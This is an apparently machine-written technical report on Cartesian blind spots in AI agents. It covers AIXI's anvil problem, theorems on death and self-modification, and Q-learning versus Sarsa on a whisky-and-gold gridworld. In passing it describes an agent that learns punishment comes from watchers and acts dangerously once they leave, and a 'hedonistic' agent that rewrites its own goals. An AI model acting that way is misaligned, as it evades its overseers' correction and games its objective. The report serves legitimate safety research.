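# Why a Trained Agent Harms Itself: Separating Cartesian Blind Spots from Exploration, Credit-Assignment and Distribution-Shift Failures

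## What a Cartesian blind spot is and how it can be mistaken

An artificial agent has a Cartesian blind spot when it fails to account for damage to its own machinery because its learning setup places it outside the world it acts on. The name alludes to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Theorists arrived at the idea by studying idealised agents that nobody could build. It is less clear whether trained agents have a similar blind spot, and this is hard to test because a trained agent can also wreck its own controls for ordinary reasons.

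An imaginary robot carries parcels around a small warehouse, simulated as a gridworld, a board of square cells on which it moves one cell at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from the AI company DeepMind, uses such boards because they keep the learning problem simple and limit confounding factors. When it is working properly, the robot earns an average of one point per step from its deliveries. One tile pays a one-time bonus of five points. Twenty steps after the robot collects the bonus, a fault develops in its controller, and from then on a random move replaces half of the moves it selects. Its average earnings fall permanently to half a point per step. One of the DeepMind environments has a whisky tile that works much like this one.

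To explain why the robot steps on the tile, it helps to separate the intended action, which its program selected, from the executed action, which its wheels carried out. The two are the same until the fault occurs, and often differ afterwards.

### The standard picture of an agent

A robot like this would normally learn by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward, a number it receives after each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes the loop between agent and environment as "the central picture of reinforcement learning". At each time step, the environment supplies a state, a description of the current situation. The agent selects an action according to its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state. The environment then returns a reward and a new state,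 and the cycle repeats.

If the state holds everything about the past that bears on the future, the problem is a Markov decision process, the model behind most of the field's theory. Agents in real systems often receive only an observation, a partial view of the state, and may need memory to make up for what they can't see. The parcel robot, for example, can see which cell it is in but has no sign of the coming fault.

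The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with a discount on rewards that come late. Writing $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows the action at time $t$, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a point that arrives twenty steps later than another counts for about an eighth as much. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts for about four fifths.

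This picture has a fixed boundary between the agent and the environment. States and rewards pass to the agent, actions pass to the environment, and nothing else crosses. The environment can change what the agent does only by giving it something to learn from or react to. It cannot directly alter the policy.

The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice, and engineers commonly place it well inside a robot's body, so that motors and sensors count as environment. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) describes a case in which a program processes the input before a neural network receives it. One can assign that program to the agent or to the environment. The two descriptions generally give different optimal value functions, which give the best return available from each state and action. But many existing algorithms behave identically under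 both descriptions once the designer has fixed the form of the function the algorithm fits.

The freedom to choose where to draw the line between agent and environment partly resolves the problem of the warehouse tile. We can treat the faulty part of the controller as part of the environment. The state then also includes whether the fault is active and a countdown to its onset. The policy sends out intended actions, and the environment corrupts half of them while the fault is active. The tile is then a hazard like a patch of oil on the floor, which standard methods can handle without special difficulty. So the standard framework can describe an agent that damages its own controls.

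The move gets harder if the tile overwrites the policy's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its choices, because the picture places these on the agent's side. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a condition under which the picture still holds. They treat the whole world as one large computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a pattern that this computation runs in some finite region, with input cells, output cells and an internal state. They prove that if the input cells are the only outside cells that influence the internal state over some number of steps, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a memory, acting on an environment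 that it partly observes.

The paper is about agents that must keep learning rather than self-damage, but its theorem is directly relevant. An agent can be made of the same stuff as the world and still fit the standard picture. The guarantee no longer applies when something reaches the agent's internals other than through its inputs, as a hammer does. One could restore the condition by counting the hammer blow as an input and the resulting breakage as an update to the internal state. The mathematics might well still work, but a designer would not normally call breakage a learning rule.

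### Agents that are part of the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses two characters to explain what the boundary leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the presses that score best. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her brain and her decisions are part of that world.

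Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded". They describe an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to the rest of the world. They warn that these features are entangled. The lack of well-defined channels and the similar parts matter most for self-damage. The warehouse can break the parcel robot's controller because the controller is an object in the warehouse, and the tile affects the controller without going through the robot's sensors. Below, "embedded agent" means an agent whose computation, memory and controls are part of the world it acts on, so that the world can change them.

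The best-known dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No physical computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as treating the environment as though it came with a slot for the agent.

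The anvil story is about what happens if such an agent has a body after all. *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, credits it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote that AIXI and a computable relative of it would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The reason he gave is that neither can conceive of an outside event changing its own computation. AIXI's definition assumes that it will go on choosing the best action until its time horizon, whatever has become of the machine underneath. (Theorists dispute whether AIXI, suitably defined, would really do this.)

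The story contains two different mistakes. The first is dropping an anvil "just to see what happens," a risky experiment that even an agent with an excellent grasp of its own construction might try if it had never seen a heavy object fall. The second, and the only Cartesian one, is that the agent cannot believe "my choices will stop coming," so no amount of evidence about anvils would help. Someone watching the anvil fall could not tell which mistake had caused it, and the same is true of someone watching the parcel robot.

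Demski and Garrabrant present embedded agency as a puzzle about what agency is. They write that they are not imagining real systems that cause trouble because they model the world badly, but they add that dualism is an approximation especially likely to break down as AI systems become smarter. Their survey therefore gives a reason to look for the defect in trained agents, but it is not evidence that trained agents have it.

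### Four ordinary explanations for the robot's step

The robot may never have found out what the tile does. This is an exploration failure, in which the agent has taken the harmful action too rarely, or never, to learn its effect. If the robot has met only harmless bonus tiles so far, all its experience favours stepping on this one. Random exploration can take a very long time to reveal the harm. Suppose the robot picks a random move one time in ten, choosing evenly among four directions, and can reach the tile only by making five moves in a row that its current policy would not select. The chance that random moves take it there on a given attempt is $(0.1/4)^5$, or about one in a hundred million. Frequent visits won't help either if every training run ends within twenty steps of the tile, because the robot then collects the bonus each time and never experiences the fault.

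Exploration is more dangerous in an irreversible (non-ergodic) environment, where some mistakes cannot be undone. If nobody repairs the robot, it cannot use what it learned about the tile. The same is true of a robot that drives down an untested stairwell, and we can explain that danger without a theory of embedded agency.

The robot may instead have experienced the harm many times without tracing it to the tile, which is a credit-assignment failure. The fault occurs twenty steps after the bonus, and in between the robot turns corners and picks up parcels, any of which might look like the cause. Reinforcement learning methods can pass a loss backwards from a bad state through earlier states to the original mistake, provided the states along the way look different from those of a healthy run. But for these twenty steps the robot observes exactly what it would have observed had it never touched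 the tile, so a policy without memory has no observation linking the loss to the tile. The robot would have the same difficulty if the tile jammed a conveyor belt after the same delay.

A third possibility is distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it is tested on. Perhaps the tile sat beside the loading bay throughout training, and the robot learned to keep away from the loading bay. If the tile is then moved to the charging point, the robot walks over it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that, for an embedded agent, having no shift at all would require an exact model of the whole relevant future and the ability to run it repeatedly during training. An experimenter can therefore make the training and test layouts match closely, but some shift will always remain outside a simulator.

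All three of these are failures of learning. There may also have been no failure, because the step pays. The bonus is worth 5 points at once. The fault costs half a point per step from twenty steps on, and discounted back to the moment of the bonus that loss comes to

$$\frac{0.5\,\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 41 points, so stepping on the tile is a serious mistake. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is only about 0.6 points, and even a robot that understood its own wiring perfectly would take the bonus every time. The better choice changes at a $\gamma$ of roughly 0.96. A shift that ends in fewer than twenty steps has the same effect as a low $\gamma$ if the controller is repaired before the next shift, because the robot collects the five points without bearing the loss.

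Leike and colleagues' distinction between robustness and specification problems is useful here. Each of their environments has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a performance function, which it doesn't observe and which captures what the designers want. When the two agree, the task is a robustness problem, and a poor score means that the agent has failed at its own objective. When they differ, the task is a specification problem, and poor scores are expected because the agents tested have no built-in mechanism for pursuing a goal they can't observe. Designers can also introduce a mismatch without noticing. The environments use no discounting, but the agents discount anyway as an optimisation trick, so an agent may act correctly under its discounted objective and still do poorly under the designers' undiscounted one.

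These explanations can overlap. A robot might have sampled the tile only a few times, with an unclear link between the tile and the fault, in a layout slightly different from the test. Fixing only one of these problems would leave the robot still stepping on the tile, and a careless reader could attribute the remaining failures to embeddedness.

### The definition used here

An agent has a Cartesian blind spot when it fails to account for damage to its own machinery because it treats itself as separate from its environment. The term applies only once exploration failure, credit-assignment failure, distribution shift and an objective that rewards the damage have been ruled out. This definition is the report's own, because Demski and Garrabrant's survey and the anvil story supply the idea of a dualistic agent but not a test that a trained agent could pass or fail.

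*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) argues that a network, the network together with the optimiser that trains it, and a whole automated training pipeline are different systems, so anyone claiming self-modification must say which one they mean. If the parcel robot is only its trained network, a fault further down the controller leaves it intact, and the tile damages something external. In this report, the agent includes its computation, memory and controls, and self-damage means a lasting loss in its sensors, controls, memory, parameters or running process, caused by its own action, so the tile does damage the robot.

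A definition by exclusion also covers any cause nobody thought to exclude, such as a network that is too small or an unlucky training run. Comparing the tile that scrambles the robot's controller with a matched external hazard helps address this. Suppose a second tile gives the same five points and, after the same twenty steps, jams a conveyor belt, which loses the robot just as many points. A robot that steps on both tiles has some general trouble with delayed losses. If it reliably learns to avoid the conveyor tile but keeps stepping on the controller tile, the most likely remaining explanation is that it fails to learn because the damage is to its own controller.

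Embeddedness is a formal artifact if it causes problems in a mathematical model of agents but not in the agents that training produces. For example, AIXI's equations might be unable to express AIXI's destruction, while the parcel robot, given enough experience, some memory and a sensible discount rate, learns to walk around the tile as it would around a hole. Embeddedness is a practical obstacle if it keeps causing trained agents to harm themselves after their designers have applied those ordinary remedies.

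When a fault only garbles the agent's moves, we can redraw the boundary between agent and environment, which makes it look more plausible from the start that the blind spot is an artifact of the formalism. The question is more open when damage bypasses the agent's inputs and alters its policy directly, because the theorem from Lewandowski and colleagues guarantees nothing in that case. The answer could also differ between a small gridworld learner and a far more capable system. Demski and Garrabrant would expect it to, and they could accept that the blind spot is a formal artifact in today's agents without giving up their main claim that the basic concepts of agency don't yet fit an agent that is part of its world.

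## Proofs about idealised agents

The suspicion that an agent could be blind to its own destruction began with AIXI. AIXI is defined precisely enough that we can check whether the suspicion is true of it, starting with what it is able to believe.

### AIXI's hypotheses

At step $t$ AIXI sends out an action $a_t$ and gets back a percept $e_t$, which is an observation together with a reward. An environment is a rule $\nu$ that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the actions and percepts so far. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses a weighted mixture of all the environments in a class $\mathcal{M}$:

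$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

The class contains every rule whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, including every computable environment. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. After each percept, weight shifts toward the hypotheses under which that percept was more likely. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under this mixture.

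The hypothesis "I run on a computer inside this world" is not in $\mathcal{M}$. Every $\nu$ takes actions as given and returns percepts. None assigns a probability to the actions, so none can represent an event in the world changing how AIXI chose one. Evidence can't add this hypothesis, because updating only moves weight among hypotheses already in the class.

Another obstacle is that a program that fully simulated a world with a working AIXI in it would have to compute AIXI's choices, and AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in $\mathcal{M}$, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI's planning also assumes an intact planner, as section 1 explained.

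$\mathcal{M}$ nevertheless contains hypotheses that mimic the effects of most kinds of damage. One is a warehouse in which, some time after the robot steps on a tile, random moves replace half of the moves AIXI sends. Others are worlds that ignore every action once an anvil has fallen, worlds that return only a black image and zero reward from then on, and worlds that stop returning percepts. Under any of these hypotheses, AIXI would attribute the damage to the outside world, but its predictions about reward could be exactly right.

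### Death as missing probability

The chances of all possible next percepts normally add up to one. For AIXI's environments they may add up to less, and mathematicians call such a defective distribution a semimeasure. AIXI needs them because some programs run for ever without producing their next output, and no general procedure can weed these programs out. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. Given a history $h$ and an action $a$, that chance is

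$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha).$$

If an environment gives "parcel delivered" a probability of 0.6 and "parcel not delivered" 0.3, and allows no other percept, the missing 0.1 is the probability that the agent receives no percept. AIXI chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept, so without one the interaction stops.

Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in such an environment as in one where the missing probability leads to a permanent state with a reward of zero. AIXI therefore behaves as though death were worth zero, although death does not appear in its definition. Suppose the parcel robot expects half a point per step indefinitely and discounts at $\gamma = 0.99$. Staying alive is then worth 50 points. If the designers subtract one point from every reward, staying alive is worth minus 50 points while dying is still worth zero, so death becomes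 the best option. In the usual setting, where the interaction never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policy is best.

The paper proves both parts of this claim for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once, provided some alternative has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. An agent that kills itself for this reason is not mistaken about what it is. Section 1's definition of a Cartesian blind spot excludes this case because the agent's objective rewards the damage. Trained agents can have the same incentive. If an agent loses a point at every step and the episode ends when the robot breaks, it loses fewer points by breaking early.

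AIXI itself doesn't know its environment and has to estimate the risk of death, and each step it survives makes it more confident that it is safe. For example, if one possible world carries a 10% chance of death per step and another is identical but safe, each step survived multiplies the weight of the risky world, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After twenty steps, the ratio is about 12% of its starting value. Martin and colleagues prove that this ratio never rises, and that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying on the path it is following tends to zero whatever the true risk. (If the risk per step is constant, AIXI will almost certainly die long before its estimate gets close to zero.) It can still assign a high probability of death to paths it hasn't taken.

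An embedded agent that updated on its own survival would become more confident that it was safe, just as a Cartesian agent would, because neither collects data from runs it did not survive. Such overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that an agent is Cartesian.

### The argument over the anvil

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) makes the fullest case that AIXI would destroy itself. The piece is a mock dialogue that draws on Yudkowsky's arguments. An invented defender called Xia proposes remedies, and Bensinger rejects them one at a time.

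Xia suggests adding programs that halt to the hypotheses, so that AIXI can predict its own end. Bensinger answers that until the anvil lands, a program that halts at that moment has predicted the same data as one that carries on. The halting program needs extra instructions, so it has less weight. He compares AIXI to someone who has had a run of strange injuries while making toast, but still has little reason to think that the next attempt will end the universe.

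Xia also suggests a sensor that reads AIXI's own transistors. Bensinger says AIXI would learn to predict the readings but would still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories. Punishing AIXI whenever it approaches a cliff teaches it what its trainers consider dangerous, but also that punishment comes from people standing near a button, so it might try the cliff once they have left. AIXI can't learn about its own death by watching others die, as people can, because it has no hypothesis that puts it in a class with other agents.

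The point about halting programs is weaker than it looks, because the extra instructions add only a fixed number of bits to a program, which later evidence could outweigh. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, pointed out in a comment on Bensinger's dialogue that AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs loop for ever without further output. But even a small reduction in prior probability matters when AIXI has no evidence about anvils.

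Other readers thought that the lack of evidence was the whole problem. They argued that the danger comes from ordinary trial and error in an irreversible environment and has nothing to do with dualism. One commenter said that only parental supervision had kept their own children from being maimed or killed by this kind of mistake. There is also a theorem that sufficiently thorough explorers eventually get destroyed. On this view, AIXI lacks the inborn caution and adult supervision that keep children alive.

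Bensinger replied that more data would teach a newborn not to drop anvils on its head, but would not teach a Cartesian agent the same. He attributed AIXI's fault to its prior, the weights it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. He wrote that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI begins with no conception of death but eventually arrives at one. The dispute is therefore about whether AIXI would draw the right conclusion from plenty of evidence about its hardware, short of actual death.

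One commenter proposed such a case, in which AIXI runs on several machines in different places, all sharing data. It can destroy one machine and discover that it can no longer see or act there, and from this it could infer what would happen if it destroyed them all. Another commenter had objected that an AIXI watching its twin's destruction learns nothing about the end of its own inputs, because they continue as before. The objection has less force against the distributed version, where some of AIXI's own inputs stop.

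Hutter expects that the anvil will not matter in practice. According to Wyeth's summary of his view, also in the comments, AIXI will model itself by watching its actions through its camera. It would learn about its body and most of its hardware, much as someone writing on paper can see the pen and the hand holding it. The exception is perhaps the part that produces and stores its action choices, which the anvil would crush.

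### How AIXI remembers actions it did not choose

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about this for some time before discovering they had different agents in mind. AIXI's definition specifies what it does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after a history containing an action it would never have chosen, which is the kind of history a damaged controller produces.

Suppose AIXI is running the parcel robot and has stepped on the tile. The fault sets in, and AIXI selects north but the wheels take the robot east. The obvious way to extend AIXI's definition to this case is to record the executed action. The history then contains "east", the camera shows the robot moving east, and the reward is what a move east usually brings, so nothing in the history needs explaining. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a clumsy friend, whose bad moves reveal nothing about the rules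 of the game.

The robot earns less after the fault, but the bad moves in its history fully account for the loss. The hypothesis that the tile scrambles moves loses weight, because every recorded move has had its normal effect. AIXI also plans as though it will choose all its future moves well, so it will step on the next tile for five points. It would do the same after a thousand such faults, even if engineers repaired it every time. It would learn to avoid a matched external hazard, such as the tile that jams a conveyor belt. In this version AIXI does have a Cartesian blind spot, and none of the ordinary explanations accounts for it.

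Wyeth's alternative discards the record of executed actions. The agent works out what it would have selected at each past step, using only the percepts:

$$a^*_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_{<t},\,e_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{AIXI}}$ is AIXI's policy and the subscript $<t$ means everything before step $t$. The agent calculates its first action, uses that to calculate the second, and so on up to the present. The reconstructed history contains "north" at the step where the camera shows the robot moving east. The agent needs to explain this mismatch, and $\mathcal{M}$ contains a good explanation, a warehouse in which stepping on the tile scrambles later moves.

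Wyeth proved an equivalence theorem for this version. Let $f$ be the rule that turns intended actions into executed ones, let $\mu$ be the real environment, and let $\mu_f$ be the same environment with the corruption counted as part of it. This redraws the boundary as in section 1. Then the recalculating agent, acting in $\mu$ with its actions corrupted, receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI would in $\mu_f$. It follows that the two have the same expected reward:

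$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the recalculating policy and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ is that policy after corruption. If $f$ is computable, $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and the agent can learn about damage to its controls as it would about any other hazard. Studies of modified-action decision processes, in which something alters an agent's actions before they take effect, examine the same issue in learning agents.

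An equivalence theorem doesn't by itself stop AIXI from dropping an anvil on its own hardware, since AIXI might still be badly informed about $\mu_f$. Wyeth therefore relies on engineers teaching AIXI before they connect any powerful actuators. They let it learn physics and interfere with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm. AIXI observes that its actions go wrong in a regular way when someone disturbs a particular object. Once it knows the physics, the hypothesis that its actions pass through that object takes few extra bits to specify, and implies that crushing the object would ruin those actions permanently. AIXI would then avoid the anvil, although it still couldn't believe that its choices depend on the hardware.

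Bensinger's Xia had proposed similar training, in which a magnet on a fuse slows one of AIXI's arms. Bensinger objected that training won't help much if the tampering makes AIXI forget the tampering. Wyeth's theorem does not remove this objection, because in the theorem $f$ corrupts only actions. The agent must still remember its percepts correctly and recalculate its past choices without error, and damage to its memory or processor could prevent either. Wyeth acknowledges that a real machine could only approximate the recalculation, and the step from harmless tampering to avoiding anvils is an informal argument.

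### Agents that know they can change themselves

AIXI has to infer from experience that an action can damage it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that know this from the start. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. A robot that patches its own code makes this kind of choice, and so does a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock, even if it didn't intend to change its policy.

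The paper compares several ways of scoring such choices. Let $u$ be the agent's present utility function, a generalisation of reward, let $\pi$ be the policy under evaluation, and let $\pi_{t+1}$ be the policy that the choice would install. With some notation left out, two of the scores are

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}\left[u+\gamma V^{\pi}\right],\qquad Q^{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}\left[u+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\right].$$

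An ignorant agent values the future as if $\pi$ will go on making its choices. A realistic agent values the future as its new policy will actually shape it. (A further, "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, and does best by rewriting its goals so that everything counts as perfect.)

Everitt and colleagues prove that the ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. Two choices with the same action in the world get the same score even if one of them wrecks the agent's policy, so the agent may damage itself by accident. They also prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least along the path the agent actually follows. They admit it is nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because the score counts exactly what the designers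 want.

The five extra points on the warehouse tile turn the ignorant robot's indifference into a preference for stepping on it, because that robot expects no loss. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the realistic robot weighs the five points against a loss of about 41 and walks around the tile. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is worth only 0.6 points and both robots step on the tile, so an experiment with heavy discounting couldn't distinguish the two.

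The paper notes that an agent could still optimise the ignorant score even if its world model includes self-modification. A robot might correctly predict that the tile will break its controller, yet leave this out when it calculates the value of a move. Evidence that an agent knows about the damage is therefore not enough to show that its choices take the damage into account. The theorems also assume that the agent knows which of its actions modify it, and the paper describes learning this from experience as an important next step.

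### Small errors in reasoning

The guarantee for realistic agents depends on perfect optimisation. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study an agent that predicts the effects of self-modification correctly but optimises slightly less than perfectly. Their $\varepsilon$-optimiser makes choices whose expected discounted utility is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best available.

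Discounting can make a small allowance at the start cover a very large loss later. Suppose the agent changes itself in a way that will cost it $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards, measured at step $t$. Viewed from the first step, the cost is only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent still qualifies as an $\varepsilon$-optimiser if that is no more than $\varepsilon$, so the later loss can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

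If each step is worth at most one, the second term is the most utility the agent can lose. Let $\varepsilon$ be a thousandth of that maximum. The permitted loss then reaches the maximum in just under 700 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, and in about 67 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Tětek and colleagues construct an example that comes within a factor of $\gamma$ of this bound, so the bound isn't merely a result of loose algebra.

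Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong information fare better. If an agent's utility function is off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, its total loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and this limit does not grow with time. Similar fixed limits hold for errors in its beliefs about the world or in its discount rate. Such an agent keeps choosing what is best according to its nearly correct information, and it has no reason to turn itself into a worse agent.

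These are worst cases. The agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step, and the authors say that their results don't mean every such agent will do this badly. They also keep the agent formally separate from its environment because they lack an adequate theory of embedded agents. But the theorem shows that an agent can fully understand self-damage and still damage itself because it is careless about distant losses. The conveyor-belt tile would help to identify this cause too, since such a robot should be about equally careless with both tiles.

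### Putting the agent's actions inside the model

Theorists have also tried removing the barrier by having the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. In the simplest design, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, the agent treats the alternating string of actions and percepts as the output of one unknown program. To evaluate an action, it predicts what is likely to follow that action in the string. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this design would fail.

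Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple world, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action. Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which program is running, and some sequences can keep misleading it.

An adversary has to choose that sequence. The analysis is worst-case because joint AIXI's own actions, like AIXI's, come from a process outside its hypotheses, so it is hard to guarantee anything about them. A working joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

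A small mathematical change called normalisation, which rescales each prediction so that the probabilities of all possible next symbols add up to one, removes much of the problem. With this change, the agent's predictions converge on the truth in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter, who make this change, suspect that the result does not extend to environments that involve chance, such as a controller that randomises half of its moves, but the question is open. A drawback is that normalisation removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death, so a normalised agent would have to represent its death in some other way, such as a permanent state with no reward.

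Other designs allow the agent to appear in its own hypotheses. One uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle themselves. The oracle puts the agent and its environments at the same level of computational difficulty, removing the obstacle that kept AIXI out of its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting "reflective AIXI" an excellent approach, although it still needs unlimited computing power. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and modelled the agent as only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its world. Their model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence.

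In November 2025, a group based mainly at Google developed the reflective approach into a general framework. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each including the agent's own policy and its surroundings. An agent's predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among those it considers. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a class of universes that meets this condition and still includes every computable universe.

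An agent of this kind could, in principle, have the hypothesis that its moves will become random once the anvil lands, and it would not need Wyeth's recalculation. The paper's main application is cooperation, where an agent can use its own behaviour to predict others like it. The paper's convergence result covers only the history the agent lives through, so it guarantees nothing about an anvil the agent has never seen fall.

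### From proofs to trained networks

The neural network in a parcel robot has no fixed list of hypotheses that leaves out its own hardware. With a large enough network and suitable data, training could teach it that the robot's moves go wrong some time after the robot steps on the tile. AIXI's inability to represent itself is therefore no reason to think that a trained network has the same limitation. The reassuring theorems don't apply to trained networks either, because they require unlimited computation, and Wyeth's also requires an exact reconstruction of what an ideal agent would have done. Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people build may behave in ways their analysis misses.

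The proofs are more useful for identifying which design choices produce the blind spot. AIXI, in its simplest extension, ignores the controller tile because it records executed actions as its own and values each move as though it will always choose well afterwards. A programmer can build both design choices into an ordinary learning algorithm. We should then expect the robot to learn to avoid the conveyor tile but keep stepping on the controller tile, however often the fault occurs. If the algorithm instead learns from the total reward the robot actually collects after each visit, its data reflect the reward lost to the fault, and these proofs give no reason to expect a blind spot.

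Large pretrained models may be further from AIXI than a small gridworld learner is. Meulemans and colleagues observe that systems built on foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, predict actions and percepts together, as do the embedded agents they study. Such a system can at least represent the possibility that its future actions will go wrong, but no theorem establishes whether it would use that prediction when choosing actions.

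## Gridworld tests where an action corrupts the agent's later choices

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can combine the two design choices that blind AIXI to the controller tile. Unlike AIXI, it runs on an ordinary computer, so researchers can test whether a trained agent keeps damaging its control over its own actions no matter how often it experiences the consequences.

### The whisky and gold environment

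Leike and colleagues built a small room in which an agent earns 50 points for picking up gold, which ends the episode. The agent loses one point per step, and the episode ends after 100 steps if it hasn't reached the gold. On the direct route to the gold is a flask of whisky, which the agent earns 5 points for drinking. Drinking also raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its moves that it picks at random, to 0.9, so a drunk agent takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, which gives it a chance to adapt. The designers wanted it to walk around the flask.

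The environment tests a case that the proofs about self-modifying agents in section 2 don't cover, in which an agent changes itself through actions in the world whose effects it doesn't know at first. Leike and colleagues noted that hardly anyone had studied such agents.

They tested Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. Their version had two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for one million steps with a discount rate of 0.99. Until it drank, it picked a fifth of its moves at random. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because their other agent, A2C, was unstable.

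Rainbow DQN learned to drink the whisky. When the team replaced its Q-learning update with the one from Sarsa, the resulting agent, Rainbow Sarsa, learned to walk around the flask. Both versions could see whether they were drunk, and both had the same kind of network and the same amount of training, which suggests that the update rule caused the difference. The team did not run this test on A2C because it has no set rate of random moves for the whisky to raise.

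### What the two update rules calculate

Both algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. On a small board the estimates fit in a table, and Rainbow's network approximates such a table. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Q-learning then makes the change

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\right]$$

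and Sarsa makes the change

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards its new target. The Q-learning target values the new state by the best action available there, while the Sarsa target values it by $a'$, the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action was random. Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action.

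As a simplified example without discounting, suppose the gold is four steps away whether the agent goes through the flask or around it, but an agent that drinks takes 30 steps on average to reach it. Walking around the flask earns $50-4=46$ points. Drinking earns an average of $5+50-30=25$ points, which is 21 fewer.

Q-learning nevertheless values drinking at 51. Working backwards from the gold shows why. When the drunk agent moves onto the gold from the cell next to it, it earns 50 points and loses one for the step, so the estimate for that move settles at 49. One cell further back, the move towards the gold loses a point and leads to a cell whose best estimate is 49, so its estimate is 48. On the flask's own cell, the best estimate is 47. The step onto the flask earns 5 points, loses one and leads to that cell, so its estimate is $5-1+47=51$.

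The agent spends most of its drunken episodes going the wrong way, and the table reflects this, with lower estimates for moving away from the gold than for moving towards it. But the Q-learning target uses only the highest estimate, which assumes that the drunk agent will take the best move. Sarsa's target usually includes the estimate for a random move, so the reward lost by wandering lowers the estimates cell by cell until the one for drinking falls to about 25.

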